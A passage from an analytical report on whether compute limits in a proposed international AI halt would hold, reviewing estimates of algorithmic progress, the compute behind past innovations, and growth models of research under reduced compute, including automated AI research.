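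The switch from the LSTM to the early transformer contributes a factor of 352 to that total, and later refinements to the transformer contribute 2.6. The remaining 3.7 comes from a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. A rule published in 2020 favoured very large models, but the Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that developers should have used smaller models and more data. Because these factors multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where the switch accounts for 72% of the gain, the correction for 16% and the later refinements for 12%.

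### How large a jump the transformer was

Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at only a factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. In their equation, the transformer lowers the reducible loss (the part above the floor) by 4.6% at every scale, and they attributed other efficiency gains to the passage of time. If the transformer's advantage grew with scale, they would have counted much of that growth as steady yearly progress.

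*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates the problem with an imaginary field that adopts the transformer in 2018 and then only adds compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, a trend study would report a tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, even though the algorithms had not changed. Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect with mixture-of-experts models of growing size, whose efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not rise relative to ordinary transformers.

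Comparisons from around the time the transformer was invented fall between the two estimates. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calculates a gain of 20 to 50 from translation tests in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate of 61. The constants fitted by Gundlach and colleagues give about 90 at the compute of the smaller 2017 model. Their extrapolation may therefore be somewhat high, although translation is a different task and the rival systems were not all LSTMs.

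The figure of 352 is fragile. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives total gains from 485 to 35,860. The total has also fallen with each version of the paper. The first version gave more than 20,000, though for the larger budgets of 2025. For the period to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives 6,930, and the latest version gives 3,360. The share due to scale-dependent changes has stayed close to 90%. The transformer's gain at large scale was probably well above 7, but nobody knows it to within a factor of ten.

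For a halt, the size of this jump matters more than the average rate, because a 352-fold gain would eliminate a hundredfold safety margin. Sixteen H100s can perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a little over nine days, so a hidden cluster could have obtained the full gain.

Progress after the jump was much slower. By the paper's figures, the refinements and the correction together improved efficiency 9.6-fold between 2017 and 2023 at a fixed 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or by a factor of about 1.5 each year. At that rate, a hundredfold margin would last 12 years. If the estimated gains from data and mixture-of-experts designs all came in the same six years, efficiency would have roughly doubled each year, and the margin would last 7 years. Governments watching such a trend could reasonably feel safe, but another jump could shorten the margin abruptly.

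### The XLab study

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) sorted seven well-known advances into two classes. Compute-independent advances help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent advances provide their main benefit only with a lot of compute.

They classed the transformer as compute-dependent, along with mixture-of-experts designs (a gain of 7 to 11) and sparse attention (4.8 to 7), in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. Multi-query attention is also in this class, though it mainly saves memory when a finished model runs and has a training gain of about 1. The compute-independent advances are layer normalisation and rotary encoding (about 1.7 each) and FlashAttention, which reorganises the same arithmetic so that chips finish it sooner. Most of these estimates come from the papers that introduced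 the methods, and several depend on a single comparison.

The team then tested five of the seven on small versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
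| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sparse attention nearly doubled the compute needed in the smaller model and raised it only slightly in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues treat this as confirmation of their classes, but it is weak evidence because the table shows no gain for either compute-dependent method at either size. The table also conflicts with the losses published beside it. Both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which means a gain of at least 1 by the study's formula.

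A bigger problem is that the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. These methods seem to depend on scale too, but in the opposite direction from the compute-dependent ones. All the runs stopped after 50,000 training steps, while full training takes about 600,000, so some of the gains may reflect only faster progress early in training.

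Josephson (2025), a co-author, went further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, attributing perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to compute-dependent advances. He argued that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate these advances. If he is right, a limit on compute would hold back the discovery of new methods as well as their use, though he expects smaller improvements to continue.

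### What scale dependence would mean for a compute limit

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that much of the threefold yearly fall in compute requirements assumed in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues came from training ever larger models, which a halt would prevent. If so, a cap on training runs would stay effective for longer, and the case for banning research would be weaker.

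Forethought estimates that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP, compared with every 7 months at the frontier. A hundredfold margin would last 7.2 years at the slower rate and 3.9 at the faster one. These estimates come from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. A more basic problem with using them to design treaties is that past progress was slow only at scales far below any limit that inspectors could enforce. Sixteen H100s perform 10^18 FLOP in about a minute. Monitoring under the draft agreement starts at 10^22 FLOP, where the constants in the paper's latest version give a gain of about 3,200-fold from 2012 to 2023, almost the same as at the 2023 frontier.

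Forethought's argument is stronger for future methods, because the frontier has moved on to about 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that someone invents a method whose advantage over today's transformer grows with compute as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, and that it is worth a hundredfold at 10^26 FLOP. The gain formula then gives these values at smaller scales:

| Training compute | Gain from the new method | Time on 16 H100s |
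|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 0.5 | 1.7 hours |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.1 | 17 hours |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.8 | 7 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 17 | 2 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 | 200 years |

With this method, a frontier developer gains a hundredfold in compute efficiency, while a hidden cluster running for a week gains less than threefold. For a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today, the method would cut the requirement 7.6-fold. Reaching 10^22 FLOP would take two more inventions of the same kind, which would cut the requirement a further 4.3-fold and 2.9-fold. A low compute limit would therefore lose its effect much more slowly than the frontier trend suggests.

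Small experiments can mislead. With the same numbers, a researcher who tested the method at 10^20 FLOP would find that it doubled the compute needed, and would probably drop it. A real example is the correction to the balance between model size and data. By the formula from Gundlach and colleagues, it gave almost no gain in compute efficiency at 10^19 FLOP, a gain of 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 times at 10^24.

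Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. In the experiments for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, one model recipe beat GPT-2's when trained with 10^17 to about 3 × 10^18 FLOP but did worse at 10^19, though the worse result may have been noise. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that work at small scale but fail at large scale.

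All this depends on how much compute a new method needs before it overtakes the old one. In the example, the amount is just below 10^21 FLOP. Judging by the fitted constants, the transformer overtook the LSTM at around 10^13 FLOP and was already about six times as efficient at 10^15, so anyone with a single graphics card could have noticed the improvement. If the next major advance also overtakes the old method at such a small scale, researchers will still be able to find it under a low compute limit, and a small cluster will still get most of its benefit.

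### Whether small experiments are enough

Researchers can train a series of models of increasing size, fit a line to the results and see which method improves faster, rather than judge an idea by one small run. On these grounds, a reader of the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* objected that Josephson should have asked whether small experiments can predict which methods will work at large scale, even if the methods do little at small scale.

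The same reader pointed out that the final training runs in the papers introducing the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention used only about 10^19 FLOP, and that the inventors probably found the ideas with less compute. Sixteen H100s can do 10^19 FLOP in about ten minutes.

Another reader noted that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from experiments with a thousandth of the compute. At that ratio, a team limited to 10^22 FLOP could forecast results at 10^25, ten times the level at which the draft agreement bans training. Gundlach and colleagues also used little compute, running their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, chips from 2017 with a combined speed close to that of one H100. But they were studying designs already known to work, which is easier than finding a new one.

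Josephson had anticipated part of this objection, which he credits to the researcher Tom Davidson. He replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal effects that an independent researcher would miss. The draft agreement would require any cluster of that size to be in a monitored facility, so a halt would remove the mid-sized experiments that Josephson thinks laboratories rely on.

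Extrapolation also identifies large improvements more reliably than small ones. A 25% error in the exponent gap changes the estimated total gain by a factor of seven to eleven, but even the lowest estimate, 485-fold, would have led researchers to choose the modern transformer over the LSTM. The same error would make it hard to choose between two ideas that are each expected to give a 20% improvement. Most of the advances that don't depend on scale gave gains of less than 1.5-fold, so confining researchers to small clusters could slow the accumulation of small gains. It would protect much less against a rare, very large gain, which is the greater danger to a halt.

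### Public methods and future jumps

The transformer, the Chinchilla correction and mixture-of-experts designs are public, so a covert project can use them from the first day. Any estimate of the compute needed today for a dangerous capability already includes their benefits. Their dependence on scale therefore gives a halt no extra protection, and a ban on research would come too late to suppress them.

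Mixture of experts may depend on scale more than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They used a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites two studies with higher estimates, one of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. If these estimates are right, the gain is large even at scales that a small hidden cluster can reach.

Scale dependence can therefore help a halt only against undiscovered methods, and the historical evidence about those consists of two or three large advances. Some readers of the LessWrong announcement of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* thought that progress would be slow if compute stopped growing, because the other improvements were so small. Another replied that if two changes produced nearly all the gain, nobody can say how much a third would add. Forethought accepts both that progress at constant compute was slower than people had believed and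 that the past is a less reliable guide to the future.

Restricting research while training runs keep growing looks less promising, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements more obvious. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, a proposal that would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by a huge margin at today's scale. Research restrictions would therefore be easier to sustain alongside a firm limit on compute than as a substitute for one.

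### Loss and capability

Both teams measured pre-training loss, and neither tested the post-training behind much of the recent improvement in mathematics and programming. The main post-training technique is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces its successes. Forethought expects the gains from this technique to depend strongly on scale, because a model that never solves a problem has no success to reinforce, and small models seem to stop improving sooner. Epoch AI likewise thinks that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Nobody has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning change with compute, so it is plausible but unproven that a low compute limit would hold them back.

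Better data, by contrast, may favour small projects over large ones. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data lost its value as compute grew. Epoch AI also thinks better data is a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms for the recent gains made with little extra training compute. A small model trained on well-chosen data could therefore acquire a dangerous skill sooner than the experiments on loss imply.

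## Publication records: how much compute past innovations took

Experiments like these measure how much a known method helps, but not how much computing it takes to find one. If useful research needed thousands of chips, a limit on chips would stop most of it without anyone having to ban an idea. The papers that introduced today's methods give a partial record of experiment compute, the computing power researchers used to test their ideas.

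In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett examined the publication record for two models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Both were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers had described the training in detail. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations from 2014 to 2024 that went into these models and their predecessors. The innovations include new model designs, data preparation methods, low-precision arithmetic, scaling laws and methods for spreading one training run over many chips.

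### How Barnett estimated the compute

Barnett estimated two quantities from the original paper for each innovation. Total operations is the training compute summed over every model in the paper, including the ablations. Hardware capacity is the combined speed of the team's chips in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. For comparison, an H100 runs at 989 TFLOP/s in a standard 16-bit number format.

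"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, trained all its models on one machine with 8 P100s, an older Nvidia chip. Together these chips ran at 85 TFLOP/s, less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. The experiments used 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total.

Testing an innovation can take a lot of hardware but hardly any operations. ZeRO saves memory during training by splitting up data that each chip would otherwise store in full. It doesn't change the mathematical result, so testing it took only a few training steps, but those steps ran on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

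| Innovation | Year | Total FLOP | Hardware in H100-equivalents | Time to repeat on 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.09 | 1.4 hours |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Negligible | 51 | Needs more chips |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 | 22 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | Unknown | 5 months |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Unknown | 18 months |

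The times in the last column are based on the chip speeds assumed in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. In an afternoon, eight H100s could repeat the experiments behind the transformer, the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues identified.

### What a cap would have ruled out

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute, either a limit on total operations or a limit on the combined speed of a researcher's chips. About half would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than 8 H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

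*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the median compute for the 36 innovations in the catalogue at about 10^21 FLOP. The 18 below that figure include 12 of the 15 innovations from 2021 or earlier, 6 of the 13 from 2022 and 2023, and none of the 8 from 2024. A cap of 10^21 FLOP would have had little effect on the research of the 2010s but would have ruled out every 2024 innovation in the catalogue, at least in the form its inventors tested.

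The result for 8 H100s is less certain because Barnett could find hardware figures for only 23 innovations, of which 13 (57%) used the equivalent of 8 H100s or fewer. Another 13 innovations had no hardware figure, but 12 of them took more than 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, so they may well have used more hardware than the cap allows. If all 12 did, the share possible under the cap drops to 39%.

Some of the nine innovations that took negligible FLOP still needed more hardware than a desktop computer. Eight of the nine have hardware figures, and six of those figures exceed 8 H100s, one only slightly. Most of the six are ways to train a single model on many chips, so a project with 8 chips would have little use for them.

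### The trend and its extrapolation to 2028

For the 27 innovations that took more than negligible FLOP, total operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing speed per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were spending more money on experiments as well as buying better chips.

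If both trends continue to 2028, the median hardware capacity will be 10^6 TFLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. Among innovations that use more than a negligible amount of compute, the median will take 10^24 FLOP, which eight H100s would need four years to perform. Barnett accepts that caps at these levels might slow progress, even though they would still be 10 to 100 times below the resources used to train frontier models in 2025.

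This forecast is rough, since over four years the confidence interval for growth in FLOP alone covers an elevenfold range. The trend also measures how much compute researchers chose to use when chips were plentiful, and Barnett found that teams with more hardware used more operations. At least six of the eight innovations from 2024 came from the developers of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, who had large clusters and good reason to test an idea thoroughly before committing to an expensive training run. Their experiments are weak evidence of how little compute a team without such a cluster could have used to reach the same result.

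### Eight chips running for a year

A cap on hardware limits how fast researchers can work, but they can go on using the same chips for as long as they like. The compute that n chips supply is

F = n × s × u × T

where s is the peak speed of one chip, u is the fraction of that speed the researchers achieve, and T is the running time. With the draft agreement's 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, s is about 2 × 10^15 operations a second for an H100, and 8 of them supply about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. That is enough for some 250 projects of 10^21 FLOP each, or one every 35 hours.

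It also exceeds the compute used in the published experiments for every innovation in the catalogue except multi-token prediction. Together, the experiments for all 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, half of what DeepSeek used for the main training of DeepSeek-V3. In four weeks, 8 H100s could perform as many operations as the experiments for the 24 innovations that used the least compute. Matching the other 12 would take the same 8 H100s nearly six years.

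Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic", and research would probably run slower than they assume. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% utilisation for ordinary pre-training and note that experiments waste more time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting. With 16-bit arithmetic and 25% utilisation, the yearly supply falls to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough for about 60 projects. Some of the larger experiments also used models that might not fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on 8 H100s.

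### Compute missing from the papers

Researchers seldom publish their failures, so Barnett's figures are a lower bound on the compute the inventors used. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026), a paper on language models that process raw bytes, is unusual in disclosing that the whole project took substantially more compute than the reported experiments, because of early exploration and tests that the team did not report.

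Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, checked how common such gaps are. For 140 papers, they asked the first author how many GPUs the work had actually used. The answer was higher than the paper's figure in 46% of cases and lower in 15%. Some authors explained that they had run extra experiments, or had reported only the set-up they used most.

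Company accounts suggest that the missing compute could be large. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, machine-generated training data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, not of FLOP, and they don't show how much exploration went into any one innovation.

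If every project actually took ten times the compute reported in its paper, 14 of the 36 innovations would still fall below 10^21 FLOP. Under the draft agreement's assumptions, 8 H100s could complete 25 projects a year, even at 10^22 FLOP each.

Barnett's figures also leave out most of the later work that confirms an idea at scale, which matters because small tests can mislead when an improvement depends on scale. The Muon optimiser, an alternative to AdamW that neither of Barnett's two models used, illustrates the gap between finding a method and confirming it. The blogger varunneal writes that Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. One run took 3 minutes on 8 H100s, according to a copy of the contest's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. That is roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter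 per token.

*MuonAll* (2025) describes a later test of Muon on a model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. That took about 10^23 FLOP, some 200,000 times as much as one speedrun. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports further tests by another team, in runs of up to 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 have since adopted Muon for large-scale training.

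A laboratory about to spend millions of dollars on a training run needs that kind of confirmation, but a covert project with a small cluster only needs to know that the method works at the scale it can run. Even the larger test could be repeated on 8 H100s in about five months.

Barnett also counts only the paper that introduced each innovation and ignores the research it built on. This omission hardly matters for a halt, because that research is already public.

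### Research with fewer chips

Other gaps in the record could make the requirements look too high. Researchers short of compute would run smaller tests and abandon weak ideas sooner, and they would probably look for different kinds of improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that recent methods favour large scale because compute was growing while researchers developed them. A halt would make methods that work on small clusters more attractive. The record can't be used to estimate the size of this effect, because it covers only years in which leading laboratories had a growing supply of chips.

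Excluding post-training probably also led Barnett to overstate how much compute research takes, since post-training has generally taken less. Hao and colleagues found that papers on pre-training reported significantly more GPUs than papers on post-training or on running finished models. This may be changing as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

Publication records probably understate the compute that past innovations took, because they exclude closed laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the largest clusters, and some of their unpublished methods may have come from experiments that no outside team had the compute to run. But if a method is secret, an outsider can't tell whether it could have been found with less compute.

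Small compute budgets are normal across the wider field. Hao and colleagues examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models accepted at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. Only about one in six disclosed the number of GPUs used, and the median among those was 4. Most of this work would not advance the frontier, and only 13% of it concerned pre-training. Barnett's catalogue is smaller, but it is better evidence about the compute needed for frontier advances because it lists methods that developers of strong models thought worth using.

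AI agents have begun to do this sort of small-scale research. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents, built on models that newer ones have since overtaken, spent two weeks trying to improve the optimiser in a version of the speedrun. They completed about 10,000 runs in 14,000 chip-hours, which 8 chips could supply in ten weeks. Their best result reached the target in 2,930 training steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning and combining published methods, but they failed to improve on the baseline when the company required them to come up with new ones, and it is not obvious that more chips would have helped.

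Fortune (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who built a similar system, expects swarms of agents to tune small models and then try the best ideas on larger ones. A small cluster can then do most of the searching, but checking which results hold for larger models still requires a larger cluster.

### The smallest useful amount of hardware

The publication records don't establish the minimum compute an innovation needs. Six of the 23 innovations with hardware figures, including the transformer and AdamW, came from teams whose chips were together slower than one H100. On the draft agreement's assumptions, one H100 running for a year could supply about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, enough for 30 projects of 10^21 FLOP each. But all six innovations date from 2021 or earlier, when there may have been more simple improvements left to find.

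Some more recent innovations took no more than 8 H100s. FlashAttention and a widely used memory-saving form of attention, published in 2022 and 2023, each took the equivalent of fewer than 3, and contestants developed Muon on 8. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 8 H100s would have cost around $250,000 in 2025. They suggest that their limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters might have to be lowered to 8. That would halve the speed of research on a lawful unmonitored cluster, but this kind of work would still be possible. Scher also considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable.

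## Growth models: how far limits on compute slow research

Barnett's catalogue records how much compute individual discoveries took. To judge whether a limit on compute would make a separate ban on research unnecessary, governments would also need to know how fast the whole field would progress with fewer chips. Growth models are the main tool for estimating that. Economists developed them to explain how research raises productivity, and forecasters have adapted them to AI.

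### Research effort and harder ideas

In these models, labour and experiment compute together produce research effort, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A simple version is

growth rate of S = c · K^a · L^d / S^b

where S is algorithmic efficiency, K is experiment compute, L is labour and c is a constant. The exponent a is the elasticity of research effort to compute. With a = 0.5, a tenfold cut in compute leaves a little under a third of the effort. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With b = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless effort doubles as well.

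The decay formula C0/g^t treats progress as steady, but in this model it stays steady only while the supply of researchers and chips keeps growing. If both stopped growing, an M-fold gain in efficiency would take

t = (M^b − 1) / (b · r)

years, where r is the growth rate at the start. The table applies this to a hundredfold safety margin, starting from a threefold yearly gain (r = 1.1) and taking a as 0.5.

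| b | Years the margin lasts, labour and compute frozen | Years it lasts, labour frozen and compute cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideas never get harder) | 4.2 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 52 |
| 1 | 90 | 285 |

Some evidence on b comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which cites an estimate for OpenAI in which the combined elasticity of progress to labour and compute (a + d) is 0.95 times b. Economists usually assume that the combined elasticity is no more than 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If it is between 0.5 and 1, b is in roughly the same range, and a hundredfold margin would last decades. On these numbers, a compute limit looks sufficient without any ban on research, provided that labour stays frozen, which a compute limit does not ensure, and that AI systems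 don't supply any of it.

### What a tenfold cut would do

The table covers only algorithmic efficiency. Cutting compute also slows model training, so progress in capabilities slows more than research does. To estimate the combined effect, suppose a company loses the same share of all its research and development compute, which covers experiments, AI agents doing research, and final training runs.

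Let T be the FLOP the company uses for training each year and E the effective compute it has built up. Then E grows by T · S a year, so its growth rate is T · S / E. Some models instead multiply today's efficiency, S, by all the compute ever used for training, which is a mistake here because a new algorithm doesn't improve a training run that finished years ago.

If the company's compute falls by a factor of k, capability growth immediately falls by the same factor. But the company keeps its models and methods, and the methods keep improving. Efficiency now grows faster than capability, so capability growth partly recovers, until both are growing at the same rate.

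Now compare this company with one that kept its chips, at the moment each reaches a given capability. Say the company with fewer chips progresses N times more slowly and has s times the algorithmic efficiency, since it took better methods to get there. Two equations follow, the first from training and the second from research:

1/N = s / k

1/N = k^(−a) · s^(−b)

The first gives s = k/N. Substituting that into the second gives N^(1+b) = k^(a+b), or

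N = k^((a+b)/(1+b))

With k = 10, a = 0.5 and b = 1, progress is N = 10^0.75, or about 5.6, times slower, and the company needs methods 1.8 times as efficient to reach the same capability. If ideas never got harder to find, N would be 3.2. If they got harder extremely fast, the company could hardly improve its methods, and N would approach 10. The skill of AI researchers doesn't affect N, because both companies have equally good ones at equal capability.

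Simulations using a modified version of the AI Futures Model agree with the formula. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, built the model. In the median case, a tenfold cut in compute slowed progress about sixfold, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The timing of the cut hardly affected the result. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. Another important input, the elasticity a, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The model also treats development as one endless training run. Real developers sometimes have to start again from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips, so the true slowdown may be somewhat larger.

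The baseline is a company whose compute has stopped growing, which is already a severe restriction. In an earlier run of the AI Futures Model, freezing compute at the start of 2027 delayed the arrival of AI that could take over a company's coding by nine years, from 2030 to 2039. Three years of progress took twelve years, a fourfold slowdown. If a further tenfold cut in compute slowed progress another fivefold, the same progress would take about sixty years.

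### Progress in proportion to compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues asked what happens to AI capability if compute keeps growing, but more slowly. They measured capability by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that an AI agent completes in 50% of attempts. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute AI companies used also grew exponentially.

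Their model has the same law of diminishing returns, but compute is the only research input, so in the long run algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to experiment compute. If experiment and training compute grow together, the time horizon grows too, and halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon. With human labour added to the model, halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%.

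As a check, the team compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly constant. A tenfold increase in training compute went with a horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. They don't regard this as decisive because it covers only two families. They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

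This implies that a halt that froze compute would eventually end exponential progress, but not all progress. With frozen inputs and b = 1, efficiency still rises by the same absolute amount each year, so a threefold gain in the first two years becomes an elevenfold gain after ten. The conclusion depends on the assumption that research labour, whether human or AI, can't make up for missing compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a runaway acceleration from the start.

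### Whether labour can replace compute

Researchers short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully or get more out of small ones. Economists measure how well one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for research effort is

R = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute. When σ is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping. At σ = 1 the formula reduces to the product of powers in the simple model above. The value matters more the deeper the cut, as the table shows for a laboratory that keeps all its staff and starts with equal weights on the two inputs.

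| σ | Fall in research effort, compute cut tenfold | Fall in research effort, compute cut a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.2-fold | 3-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 5.5-fold | 500-fold |
| 0 | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are good substitutes. This method gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

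But the models also grew, so an experiment near the frontier took more compute every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. In that version σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that labour can't replace compute, whereas the first version implied that it easily can.

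The data are too limited to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute for every company in every year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, which suggests that the assumed ratio was badly off for at least one company. A constant error would do little harm, but if the true ratio changed over time, both results could be invalid.

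In the second version, research depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, so a halt that cut both tenfold would not slow algorithmic progress. Models would be weaker because their training runs were smaller, but researchers could do just as many experiments near the new, lower frontier. They would find methods that work at small scale, which are the ones a covert project needs. The version of the model with the tightest compute bottleneck therefore gives the least reassurance about a limit that cuts research and training compute by the same proportion.

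Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, considers Epoch AI's objection that AI research probably has a bottleneck because inputs in other parts of the economy often complement each other, though nobody has a good estimate of how tight it is. But a low elasticity of substitution (σ) gives strange results when inputs change by large factors. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, a laboratory whose only compute was a person with an abacus could at most double its rate of progress by acquiring a modern data centre. σ may be higher than that, or it may change as the inputs do. Either way, an estimate from companies with plenty of chips is a poor guide to what would happen if they lost nearly all of them.

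### When AI systems do the research

When AI systems do AI research, research labour depends on compute. Whitfill and Wu model this labour as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers that a company's chips can run. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. If this feedback more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, progress accelerates without any new chips, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion.

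If labour and compute are good substitutes (σ above 1), it requires the combined elasticity of progress to research inputs to exceed b. At σ = 1, labour's part of that elasticity alone has to exceed b. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. The OpenAI estimate of the ratio of combined elasticity to b is 0.95, just short of the 1 needed to meet the first condition, but it is far too uncertain to rule that condition out. In the same source, labour accounts for about two-thirds of the elasticity, so the ratio for the second condition is 0.64, well short of 1.

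Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes instead that the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and that fully automated research could produce far more advanced systems within months on fixed hardware. The limited number of experiments and the months needed to train each new model would slow this down, but Forethought thinks there are plausible ways around both.

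Even without an explosion, automation would shorten the time that a compute limit holds back progress. If b = 1 and AI systems do all the work, the OpenAI estimates with σ = 1 imply that a hundredfold margin would last 11 years, rather than the 90 it would last with a fixed human workforce, because the AI workforce grows with every improvement. Full automation would presumably also start with a jump in speed. Forethought estimates that software progress would initially be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. At eight times the speed, the margin would last about 16 months.

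Automation also makes research more sensitive to compute, because AI researchers run on chips too. In the same example, a tenfold cut to all chips reduces research effort ninefold, compared with about twofold when humans do the research. The margin would then last 12 years instead of 16 months. A compute limit has this advantage only if it covers the chips that run AI researchers, which a cap on training alone does not. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, so many chips would stay in service, and someone could use some of them for research unless inspectors monitored what the AI systems were doing.

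### How much AI was speeding up research in late 2026

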